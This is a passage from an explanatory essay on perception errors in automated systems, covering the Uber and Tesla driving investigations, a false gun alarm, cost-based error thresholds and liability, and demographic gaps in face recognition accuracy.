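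The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have worked, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the test software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably too favourable, because the simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally, and the system's pedestrian detection was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed of the car. Still, when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a real Volvo of the same model towards a dummy with a bicycle, the car either avoided it or slowed significantly.

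Removing the one-second delay would have helped less. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking, within Uber's limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35. The brakes would have needed more than a second to reach the permitted maximum. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With both changes, the car would have hit her at 20 to 25 mph, a speed most pedestrians survive.

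Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the sensors had captured enough information to recognise her in time. The test doesn't show which change mattered most, because the new version contained many. Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash it had already studied.

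### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Uber's software detected an object but predicted its path wrongly. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which the driver must supervise, relies on cameras alone. NHTSA is investigating crashes in which the software may not have detected that its cameras were no longer producing usable pictures.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first stage of the investigation, which began in October 2024 with four crashes and covered nine by March 2026. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

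NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is the step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

Tesla had already started updating the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In April 2025 the company also said it had eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras by counting photons directly. When NHTSA upgraded the case almost a year later, it still did not know when Tesla had released this change or which cars had it.

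In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of further questions, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA asked why a 2024 update changed the poor-visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked for the threshold at which the warning appears, counts of false positives and false negatives, and any trade-offs that arose when Tesla tried to reduce false braking in poor visibility. It listed public statements, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asked whether they are accurate. A driver who believes such a statement has less reason to watch the road in fog, when FSD most needs supervision.

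Part of the dispute is about radar, which Tesla began to phase out in 2021. 快科技, relaying Electrek, reports that Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. He reportedly conceded later, in a private message, that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available.

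Glare does not affect radar, and fog and dust affect it much less than they affect cameras, so the two kinds of sensor tend to fail in different conditions. But radar also reports obstacles that aren't there, and software must then decide which sensor to trust. Uber's car killed someone even though it had three kinds of sensor. Radar might well have detected some of the vehicles that FSD missed, but we can't tell from nine crashes how much safer radar would make the cars overall. That would require crash rates per mile in poor visibility for similar cars with and without radar. The count of crashes is also uncertain, because NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

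On the day NHTSA sent the July letter, it closed an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). False braking is often only a nuisance, but a false alarm can be much more dangerous when armed police respond to it.

### A false gun alarm at a school

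In October 2025, software that searches security-camera footage for guns mistook a 16-year-old student's empty crisp packet for a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and raised an alarm. The school district's security staff checked the picture and cancelled the alarm, but the principal did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched the student. Omnilert, the company that makes the software, said the software had worked as intended, because its purpose is to pass possible threats to people for checking.

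Most alarms for rare threats are false, even when the detector is accurate. Let r be the share of observed objects that are guns, t the share of guns that the software detects, and f the share of harmless objects that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

Suppose a large school district's cameras record a million objects in people's hands each year, and two of them are guns. The software detects 95 per cent of guns and flags only one harmless object in 10,000. It will produce on average 1.9 true alarms and 100 false ones, so the share that are real is

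1.9 / (1.9 + 100) = 1.9 per cent

Detecting every gun would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 2.0 per cent. Reducing the false positive rate to one in 100,000 would raise it to 16 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the software could flag only about two harmless objects in a million.

Human checking helps a great deal. If reviewers reject 95 per cent of the false alarms and pass on 95 per cent of the true ones, about 5 false alarms and 1.8 true ones remain, so nearly three quarters of the alarms that reach the police are still false. That share could be higher if the pictures that fool the software also tend to fool people. Police who treat each alarm as a confirmed gun will therefore usually point their weapons at someone who is unarmed.

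Uber's one-second delay was a response to the same problem. Emergencies are rare, so even a good detector may raise more false alarms than true ones. Waiting a second filters out some false alarms, but it also delays braking in every real emergency.

### Correcting perception while the car is driving

Another approach is to estimate how wrong the network might be and act on the most dangerous possibility. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this on simulated cars that had to stay in their lane and keep a safe distance from a car ahead. They collected about 5,000 pairs of the car's true situation and the networks' estimate of it. They used these pairs to train another network to take an estimate and give a range of true situations that could have produced it. While the car is driving, the software steers and brakes as if the riskiest situation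 in that range were the true one. For example, if the estimated distance to the car ahead is 30 metres in fog, but the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 34, the software acts as if it were 22.

The simulations combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three methods of steering, making 54 scenarios. The car completed all of them safely when it had perfect information about its surroundings, but when it used the networks' estimates, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. In the other 45, it either left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took only 2.8 per cent longer on average to complete them.

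Miao and colleagues prove that the correction keeps the car safe if the car would be safe with perfect information and the range always includes the true situation. In tests on new data, the range included the true situation only 91.2 per cent of the time, and they attribute the 12 remaining failures to these misses. Nine of the 12 involved the same steering method, and another method had no failures. One possible reason is that some methods more often take the car into positions that were rare in the training data.

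The correction applies to measurements of the car's direction, its distance from the centre of the lane and its distance from the car ahead, but not to labels. It also relies on experts to identify in advance which conditions affect the networks, so training on rain and fog does not guarantee that the correction will work in dust.

A similar rule might have prevented the crash in Tempe. If Uber's software had calculated the possible paths of a vehicle, a bicycle and a pedestrian, and responded to the most dangerous, it could have started braking several seconds earlier. But on a busy street, almost every cyclist could swerve and almost every parked car could pull out, so a car that always planned for the worst of these would hardly move. The simulations that found a 2.8 per cent delay used roads with only one other car to avoid.

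## Choosing which errors to risk, and answering for them

Uber's engineers used a one-second delay to reduce false alarms, accepting slower braking in exchange. Anyone who sets a threshold makes a similar tradeoff, often without noticing, and a little algebra shows what the tradeoff is.

### The cost-based rule

Suppose a detector has picked out something in the road, and p is the probability that it is a pedestrian. If the system reports a pedestrian, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so reporting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Reporting nothing has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Reporting is therefore cheaper when

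(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for raising an alarm is a probability of 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 per cent. Only the ratio matters, so engineers have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, but they don't have to put a price on a life.

The rule also works in reverse. A threshold t makes sense only if a miss is (1 − t) / t times as costly as a false alarm. The threshold of 0.5 in the dusk example treats the two as equally bad, and lowering it to 0.4 treats a miss as one and a half times as bad. Few people would accept either ratio for a pedestrian and an unnecessary stop. (Here p has to be a true probability, not a raw score.)

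Most classifiers choose the most likely label, which amounts to treating every mistake as equally serious. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2023), in *What should AI see?*, give the example of part of an image that has a 60 per cent chance of being street and a 40 per cent chance of being a dog. If mistaking a dog for street is assigned a loss of 2 and the reverse a loss of 1, "street" has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and "dog" one of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A rule that minimises expected loss therefore chooses "dog", even though "street" is more likely. Choosing the most likely label minimises the total number of mistakes, but in doubtful cases it favours common things, such as road, over rarer ones, such as people.

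An earlier study by Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, shows how much the costs assigned to different errors can matter. The researchers took a network that labels every pixel of a street scene and changed only these costs. In the part of the image where the road usually is, the network with equal costs found 95 per cent of the pixels that showed people, and 90 per cent of its "person" labels were right. With "altruistic" costs, which put other road users first, it found 99.8 per cent, but only 41 per cent of its "person" labels were right. With "egoistic" costs, which put the passenger's safety and comfort first, it found 70 per cent. It also wrongly labelled so many pixels "building" that only 15 per cent of those labels were right, presumably because hitting a building would hurt the passenger. The costs were deliberately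 extreme, and no carmaker is likely to use them.

### Inductive risk

Engineers might reply that a network only estimates probabilities, and that somebody else should decide how to act on them. Philosophers of science were debating a similar reply in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

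Rudner's opponents said that scientists should report the probability and leave the decision to others. He answered that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires a judgement about how much evidence is enough. This answer is not very convincing for a network, which computes a probability without accepting any hypothesis. But the opponents' objection doesn't help engineers much either, because a car has to brake or not brake, and somebody must decide in advance which probabilities will make it brake.

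Inductive risk is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas argues that scientists also run this risk when they choose a method, record data and interpret results. In one of her examples, a test of whether a chemical gives laboratory animals cancer, a stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both. Researchers usually take the standard from tradition or from their statistics software, much as engineers choose the most likely label because it is the default.

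Another philosopher, Ernan McMullin, had argued that the people who apply a theory should weigh the consequences if it is wrong. Douglas replies that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, and that decision-makers never see many of the choices behind those statements. The second point applies well to a driver, who sees neither the threshold nor the objects that scored just below it.

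### Asking the public

It isn't obvious who should decide how heavily each error counts. In a 2023 study, Chan and colleagues put the question to the public through an online survey, in which 520 people gave 5,045 answers about photographs of European streets. Each photograph had one object highlighted, and respondents rated how serious it would be for a self-driving car to mistake that object for each of five other kinds of object. The scale rose by factors of ten from 1, as serious as mistaking a car for a bus, to 1,000,000, meaning fatal. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group of respondents to imagine being the car's passenger and the rest to imagine being outside it.

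People who imagined themselves as passengers rated mistaking a person for road at about 55,000 on average, and the reverse at about 5,200. Those who imagined themselves outside the car gave averages of about 320,000 and 11,000. Women rated mistaking a person for road at about 450,000 on average, and men at about 40,000. These averages are geometric means, so a few extreme answers do not dominate them. Chan and colleagues shuffled the answers between women and men a million times, and no shuffle produced an overall difference as large as the real one.

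They then put each group's average costs into the cost-based rule and applied it to the output of one trained network on 500 photographs. They counted a person as missed if the network labelled half or fewer of that person's pixels correctly. The two thresholds in the table follow from those costs. The table includes only misses within 46.5 metres, which Chan and colleagues took as the braking distance at 50 km/h. Precision is the share of pixels labelled "person" that were labelled correctly.

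| Source of the costs | Threshold for "person" over "road" (%) | Threshold for "person" over "vehicle" (%) | People missed | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined passengers | 9 | 50 | 534 | 85.0 |
| Men | 12 | 54 | 550 | 85.6 |
| Women | 3 | 62 | 599 | 86.0 |
| Imagined outsiders | 3 | 70 | 607 | 86.2 |
| None (likeliest label) | 50 | 50 | 745 | 88.2 |

Using any group's ratings of how serious each error was, the network missed at least 138 fewer people than when it chose the most likely label, while precision fell by only two or three points. However, it missed more people when it used the ratings of the groups that considered overlooking a person most serious. Chan and colleagues explain that these groups also gave high ratings to the opposite mistake, seeing a person where there was none, and that only the relative ratings affect which label the network chooses.

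The imagined outsiders thought it worse to mistake a vehicle for a person than the reverse, so their rule chose "person" over "vehicle" only above a threshold of 70 per cent. Across the four groups, the number of people missed rises with this threshold, which suggests that the extra misses were people labelled as vehicles. The survey counted cyclists as people and bicycles as vehicles, so some of these misses may be cyclists whom the network labelled as bicycles, and a car might brake for those anyway.

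### Objections to the survey and to low thresholds

Chan and colleagues don't recommend using the costs they collected. They point out that the majority view of what is right may be wrong, and that following it could lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities. Over half of their respondents were aged 19 to 24, and respondents on average found the survey challenging. The outsiders probably didn't expect their caution to make the network miss more people than the passengers' costs did. Chan and colleagues suggest that future surveys show people the consequences of their answers. The answers would then be better informed, but they wouldn't settle how much risk a pedestrian should bear for a passenger's convenience.

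False alarms can also injure people, for instance by causing rear-end collisions, and C(false alarm) should include these injuries. If C(miss) is 99 and engineers raise C(false alarm) from 1 to 5 to account for them, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

The probability at which a car should respond also depends on the response. Slowing down gently does little harm if nobody is there, so a car can do it at a low probability that someone is, and keep emergency braking for a higher one. Chan and colleagues also count usability as a moral consideration, because a car that brakes all the time won't sell and so can't prevent any accidents. The point is fair, but it is also convenient for manufacturers, who should have to show how many accidents they expect to prevent.

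### Responsibility without intent

Nobody who sets a threshold wants the system to miss a pedestrian. The argument that somebody is still responsible for the harm runs as follows:

1. The developer could have foreseen errors of this kind.
2. The developer could have measured roughly how often they would happen.
3. Someone chose to deploy the system with this threshold and could have chosen otherwise.
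4. Anyone who chooses to expose others to a foreseeable and measurable risk must answer for the resulting harm.
5. Therefore, someone must answer for this harm, although nobody intended it.

The first three premises are factual, and the fourth is the moral claim that connects them to the conclusion. Answering for a harm is weaker than being to blame for it. It means owing the injured person an explanation and, if the explanation isn't good enough, some form of repair.

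Suppose a company's cars encounter a million pedestrians at dusk each year, the detector misses one in 1,000 of them, and one in 50 of those misses ends in a collision. The company can't know whom its cars will hit, but it can expect about 20 collisions a year. Someone who rejects the fourth premise would have to say that the company doesn't owe those 20 people even an explanation.

Some errors are harder to foresee, and whether an error counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. Perhaps nobody predicted that reflective strips might stop a car from braking for a pedestrian, but anyone could have predicted that some kinds of clothing would cause trouble. Almost no error is foreseeable in great detail, though every error is foreseeable under a description as broad as "networks make mistakes". It is more useful to ask whether a reasonable programme of tests would have revealed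 the problem. If not, the developer has a good excuse for the first accident but not for a second of the same kind.

Nobody can measure the error rate of a network that is claimed to detect a "criminal face", because there are no correct labels for one. The second premise therefore fails for such a network, but this doesn't excuse deploying it.

Companies can also blame a human supervisor, but this shifts responsibility only if the supervisor has enough information and time to act. Uber's alert came too late for the operator to act, although the operator should already have been watching the road. A company can also foresee that a supervisor's attention will sometimes lapse. The operator's responsibility need not reduce the company's, since both can be answerable for the same death.

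The most appealing defence is that the system is safer on average than people. If human drivers would have killed 100 people and the system kills 60, deploying it is probably right. But if a different threshold would have saved 20 of the 60, the company still owes those 20 people's families an explanation for not using it. According to Chan and colleagues, a German government ethics commission recognised a "positive balance of risks" compared with human drivers in 2017 as a necessary part of the case for automated vehicles. The commission also thought that programming a car to reduce injuries overall may be justifiable, partly because doing so lowers the risk to every road user equally. A car that saved many passengers but killed more pedestrians at night would not lower everyone's risk equally, even if total deaths fell.

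### Negligence

The law of negligence doesn't require intent either. The injured person must generally show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

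B < P × L

Suppose an extra sensor costs €200 per car and lowers the chance of a death over the car's life by one in 20,000. If a court valued a life at €5 million, P × L would be €250, which is more than the sensor costs, so leaving it out would be negligent. Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, but the reasoning resembles that behind the cost-based threshold.

The injured person's main difficulty is often proof, because the company holds the test results and the reasons for choosing a threshold. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Members of the European Parliament are now divided over reviving it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable like the makers of other products,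 and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak also wants the law to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets duties for companies and doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation.

### The EU's revised product liability rules

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date one day earlier. Products already on the market remain under the 1985 rules, although a software update that substantially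 changes a product can count as placing it on the market again.

Under the directive, software, including AI systems, now counts as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody is entitled to expect a detector that never errs, so one wrong label doesn't prove a defect. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, so courts will have to decide what the public may expect of an automatic braking system at dusk. They must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which should help a pedestrian whom the system failed to detect. The existence of a better detector doesn't by itself prove that the one used was defective.

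The woman in the dark coat would have to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them. European Union rules make this easier. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. The driver's mistakes don't reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the court may reduce the woman's compensation if she was partly at fault.

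The legal rules on foreseeability and supervision resemble the moral argument. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company itself knew. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product. But a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes predictable lapses of concentration, so a carmaker can't avoid liability simply by telling drivers to watch the road.

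The directive allows compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not enough on their own for a claim. A student in the EU whom police handcuffed after a false gun alarm could claim only if the experience had caused one of the listed kinds of damage. Someone who lost a job because a network misidentified their face would have to rely on other laws, such as national negligence rules or discrimination law.

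## Unequal error rates in face recognition

A face recognition system usually applies one threshold to everybody, but it can still make far more mistakes with some groups than with others. The network turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers, and the software compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches the threshold, the system treats the two photographs as showing the same person. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people reach the threshold. A false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person fall short of it. For a group g and a threshold t, the two error rates are:

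FMR(g) = share of different-person pairs in g that score t or more

FNMR(g) = share of same-person pairs in g that score less than t

At a passport gate, a false non-match delays a traveller and a false match lets an impostor through. In a police search, a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. Raising the similarity threshold for a match lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate for every group, but it doesn't make the error rates equal across groups.

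Suppose scores follow bell curves with the same spread in groups A and B. In group A, the threshold is four standard deviations above the average different-person score and two below the average same-person score. In group B, different-person pairs score half a standard deviation higher on average, and same-person pairs half a standard deviation lower. The false match rate is 3 in 100,000 for A and 23 in 100,000 for B, about seven times as high. The false non-match rate is 2.3 per cent for A and 6.7 per cent for B, about three times as high. Both shifts are the same size, but the false match rate grows by a larger factor because false matches come from further out on the curve, as they did with a high cut-off in age checks.

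### NIST's findings

Much of the early debate about biased face recognition relied on two studies of software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested face recognition itself for similar gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. They ran 189 algorithms, mostly commercial, on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American mugshots, pictures from visa and immigration applications, and pictures of travellers entering the United States.

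False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. For most algorithms, they were two to five times as common among women as among men. They were also more common among children and the elderly. But several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data affect these differences, if Chinese developers train on more East Asian faces.

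Which groups had more false non-matches depended on the photographs. In mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate, and Asian people and American Indians had higher ones. In the border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. The mugshots were taken with a set-up designed to produce good pictures of people of all races, whereas the border pictures did not meet the usual standards. Grother and colleagues add that the mugshot result might also reflect the time between a person's two photographs.

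NIST's *FRTE Demographics* web page attributes the two kinds of error to different causes. False non-matches depend strongly on image quality, so poor photography can create a gap between groups. A camera can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and it can photograph very tall or short people's faces at an angle if staff don't adjust it. False matches occur mainly because two people's faces are similar, and the rates differ between groups even in pristine images. According to NIST, this happens when an algorithm generally gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group than from another, possibly because its training data contained too few people from the first group.

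NIST therefore uses different photographs for the two rates. It measures false matches by comparing good portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, at a threshold that allows each algorithm 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. It measures false non-matches by comparing medium-quality airport pictures with good portraits, at a threshold that allows 1 false match per 100,000. Grother and colleagues cite a study in which the false match rate was about a hundred times as high for people of the same age, sex and race as for people paired at random. A company that tests its product on random pairs will greatly underestimate how often the product confuses two young women from the same country.

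Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the demographic gaps in error rates persisted in the September 2026 results, although different algorithms now lead the rankings.

They can matter even more in a one-to-many search, which compares one face with every image in a database. If each comparison is independent, the chance that a search for someone absent from a database of N people returns a false match is

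1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

Suppose the false match rate is one in a million for one group and ten in a million for another. Searching for a person among 100,000 others from their own group then produces a false match 9.5 per cent of the time for the first group and 63 per cent for the second. NIST warns that this calculation does not fit every algorithm, because some do more than compare the images one by one. In the 2019 tests, a few developers, including the French company Idemia, supplied search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives.

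### Equal noise and unequal errors

A gap between groups can arise even when measurements are equally noisy for everyone. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) analyses this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of measurements. The gap remains even with unlimited data on both groups, so it does not depend on having too few examples of a minority.

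Suppose that 90 per cent of people average 60 on some trait and 10 per cent average 40. The overall mean is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58. If the standard deviation within each group is 8, the variance across the whole population is

8² + 0.9 × 0.1 × (60 − 40)² = 64 + 36 = 100

Now suppose that the measuring device adds random noise, also with a variance of 100, to everyone's result. Only half of the variation in the measurements is then real, so the best linear prediction moves each measurement halfway back to the overall mean:

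prediction = 58 + ½ × (measurement − 58)

The average prediction is 59 for the majority, which is 1 too low, and 49 for the minority, which is 9 too high. Although the amount of noise and the formula were the same for everyone, the minority's average error is nine times as large because the overall mean is 18 points from the minority's average and only 2 from the majority's.

If the formula included each person's group, it could move each measurement towards that group's own mean, which would remove the average error. But two people with the same measurement of 50 would then get predictions of about 56 and 44 only because they belong to different groups. The nearest equivalent in face recognition would be a separate threshold for each group. Grother and colleagues considered and rejected a related idea, thresholds tailored to individual users.

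Khani and Liang's theorem does not apply to face recognition networks, because they are not linear. But it does suggest applying the same damage to everyone's photographs and testing whether errors rise equally across groups.

### The same damage on different faces

Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, ran such a test on services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They studied face detection, the step in which software finds the faces in a picture before a recognition system can match them.

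Dooley and colleagues took 66,662 photographs from four public collections and damaged each one in 75 ways, using the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities. With the originals, that made just over five million images. The collections did not record where the faces were, so the researchers treated the number of faces a service found in the original as correct and counted an error whenever it found a different number in a damaged copy. To check this method, they marked the faces in 772 images by hand, and the two error measures agreed closely.

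The services made errors on far fewer than 1 per cent of undamaged pictures, but on at least 7 per cent of damaged ones, across every service and collection tested. Errors were about 25 per cent more likely for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin. For example, if the rate were 8 per cent for lighter skin, it would be 10 per cent for darker skin. In one collection, errors were about 25 per cent more common for the two oldest age groups than for the two youngest. In another, they were 20 per cent more common for people who looked masculine than for people who looked feminine, but the reverse was true in a third. Dim lighting had the largest effect, making errors 60 per cent more likely.

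Dooley and colleagues applied the same damage to everyone's pictures, so differences in the damage cannot explain the gaps. The original photographs still could, since the same added grain hides more of a dark face in a dim room than of a pale face in bright light. The study used artificial damage and did not investigate what caused the gaps.

*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) also tested three detectors built by academic researchers. These too were less reliable for people who were older, masculine-looking, darker-skinned or dimly lit, and the gaps were generally no smaller in the commercial services. This suggests that the companies had not found a fix that academics had missed, though the commercial tests date from May 2021 and the services may have changed since.

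### Too dark and too bright

In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022), Wu, Albiero and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 American mugshots. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the average was 139 for Black men, 144 for Black women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women. The lighting was meant to be the same for everyone, so it left many dark faces underexposed and many pale ones overexposed.

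They then compared photographs of different people using two algorithms, the widely used ArcFace and an unnamed commercial product. For each algorithm, they set the threshold so that white men had a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. The table gives false matches per 100,000 comparisons when both faces were of medium brightness and when both were badly exposed.

| Group | Bad exposure | ArcFace, medium | ArcFace, bad | Commercial, medium | Commercial, bad |
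|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Much too bright | 10 | 26 | 10 | 17 |
| White women | Much too bright | 36 | 101 | 53 | 92 |
| Black men | Much too dark | 37 | 46 | 3 | 5 |
| Black women | Too dark | 327 | 487 | 26 | 34 |

Bad exposure raised the false match rate by 24 to 183 per cent. Wu and colleagues explain that a face that is too dark or too bright contains less information to distinguish it from another such face. When one picture was dark and the other bright, false matches became rarer, but two pictures of the same person were also less likely to match. Photography can therefore affect the false match rate, although NIST finds gaps between groups even in good pictures.

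The differences between the algorithms were larger. At medium brightness, ArcFace confused Black women about nine times as often as white women, and Black men about four times as often as white men. The commercial algorithm confused Black women half as often as white women, and Black men about a third as often as white men. Brightness depends on skin as well as lighting, so two groups with the same brightness may not have been equally well exposed. However, both algorithms received the same pictures, so exposure alone can't explain why the racial gap reversed.

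*Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) used the women's photographs from the same collection to study same-person scores. White women had lower scores than Black women, even though dark skin reflects less light and might be expected to lower the scores. This agrees with the low false non-match rates that NIST found for Black people in mugshots.

Overexposure was one factor. In many of the white women's photographs, most of the skin had a similar brightness, close to white. Of the white women's photographs with a single brightness peak, 40 per cent had at least a quarter of the facial skin nearly white. Once a pixel reaches its maximum brightness, extra light can't make it brighter, so shading that would help identify the face disappears.

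Pangelinan and colleagues measured the gap by d′, the distance between the two groups' average scores relative to the spread of the scores:

d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations. One experiment used 1,000 pairs of photographs from each group in which the woman's face was almost equally bright in both photographs. The gap shrank by 46.8 per cent. Another used 3,000 pairs from each group in which at least one photograph had skin brightness spread over several peaks, a sign of better exposure. The gap shrank by 57.6 per cent. White women's average score rose by 4.7 per cent and Black women's by 1.3 per cent, so neither group did worse.

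The 57.6 per cent refers to the distance between the two groups' average scores, not to their error rates. Suppose the threshold is 3 standard deviations below white women's average score and 3.4 below Black women's. The false non-match rates are then about 0.13 per cent for white women and 0.03 per cent for Black women. If white women's scores rise enough to close 57.6 per cent of the distance, their rate falls to 0.06 per cent, and the difference in error rates shrinks by about 72 per cent. Other thresholds would give a different figure. Pangelinan and colleagues also selected existing pictures rather than taking new ones under better lights, so the selected pairs might have been easier to match for other reasons, such as less time between the two photographs.

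### The same people with different cameras

Tests for the US Department of Homeland Security come closer to isolating the camera's effect. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) report results for 148 combinations of commercial cameras and algorithms, tested with 422 volunteers in 2019 and 560 in 2020. For each combination, they looked for the set of personal characteristics that best explained the volunteers' same-person scores. The candidates included sex, age, height, eyewear, self-reported race and the measured lightness of the face.

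Lightness was in 61 per cent of the best models and race in only 6 per cent, and every model that included race also included lightness. Lighter faces generally scored higher. An earlier study by the same group tested one algorithm with 11 cameras and found that the size of this effect depended on the camera. Because the algorithm stayed the same, this is good evidence that part of the gap comes from how the images are captured. Taller people had lower scores in some combinations, probably because of the camera's height.

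Sex was a factor in 46 per cent of the models, with higher scores for men. This share fell by more than half when the researchers used reference photographs taken on the same day rather than an earlier day. Much of the difference between men and women therefore seems to come from changes in appearance over time, which better lighting would not prevent.

Race may still have affected scores in the other 94 per cent of models, because race and lightness are related, and a method that selects the best few predictors will often keep only one of two related ones. Sirotin and Vemury modelled scores rather than errors, and they left open how image quality affects pairs of different people. Their finding that lighter faces scored higher is compatible with the low scores of white women in the mugshots, because one camera can lose detail in dark faces and another in pale ones.

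### British tests of police systems

Testing several algorithms on the same photographs isolates the effect of the algorithm. The UK's National Physical Laboratory did this with photographs it took in 2022 of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras. It searched for the volunteers in a database of about 180,000 police custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

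Of two 2025 reports from the National Physical Laboratory, *Facial Recognition Technologies* covers the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database, and *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* covers an algorithm intended for a new Home Office service. The table gives the percentage of searches that returned somebody even though the person searched for was not in the database. Each algorithm's threshold is one that gave fairly similar overall rates.

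| Group | Cognitec | Idemia |
|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| White women | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| White men | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Asian women | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Asian men | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Black women | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Black men | 0.4 | 0.8 |

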